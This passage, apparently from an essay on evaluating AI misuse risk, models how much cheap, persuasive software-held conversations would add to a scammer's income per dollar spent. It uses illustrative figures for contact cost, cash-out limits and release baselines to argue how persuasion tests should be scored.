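| Software chats, half as persuasive as a person | 19,091 | $382,000 | $16.28 |
| Software chats, as persuasive as a person | 19,091 | $764,000 | $34.46 |
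| Those software chats plus the more convincing message | 48,462 | $969,000 | $44.25 |

The more convincing message reduces the scammer's income when people hold the conversations, but adds almost $10 per dollar when software holds them. A test that graded only the message would give it the same score in both cases.

The results depend heavily on the cost of contact, and realism matters more when that cost is high. If each message cost 10 cents, software chats that match a person would add only $2.63 per dollar. Adding the more convincing message would raise that to $4.49, so the message would account for about two-fifths of the combined gain, compared with about a fifth when messages cost 1 cent.

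A limit on cash-out can remove the differences between the three software options. If the scammer's accounts can take only $300,000, all three reach that limit and add the same $12.38 per dollar. A better model would then let him spend less but wouldn't increase victims' losses.

A tester would have to combine several sources of evidence to estimate these numbers. Simulations can show what conversations cost, experiments with people can compare models with human persuaders, and leaked invoices can show the price of contact. The estimate should be a range, because nobody knows how many people who reply to a real scam would pay a machine. The unit also assumes that the scammer spends his savings on reaching more victims. If he keeps them as profit, cheaper conversations don't increase losses.

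The choice of baseline matters most when a company is deciding whether to release a new model. Suppose scammers can already download a model that holds a conversation as well as a person for $0.10. A new model that does the same for $0.05 would add only $1.73 per dollar spent, because most of the remaining cost is in getting replies. A new model that still costs $0.10 but persuades twice as many people to pay would add $36.36. Doubling the payment rate may be much harder than halving the price, but the comparison shows that persuasion tests could become more useful once cheap conversation is available to everyone.
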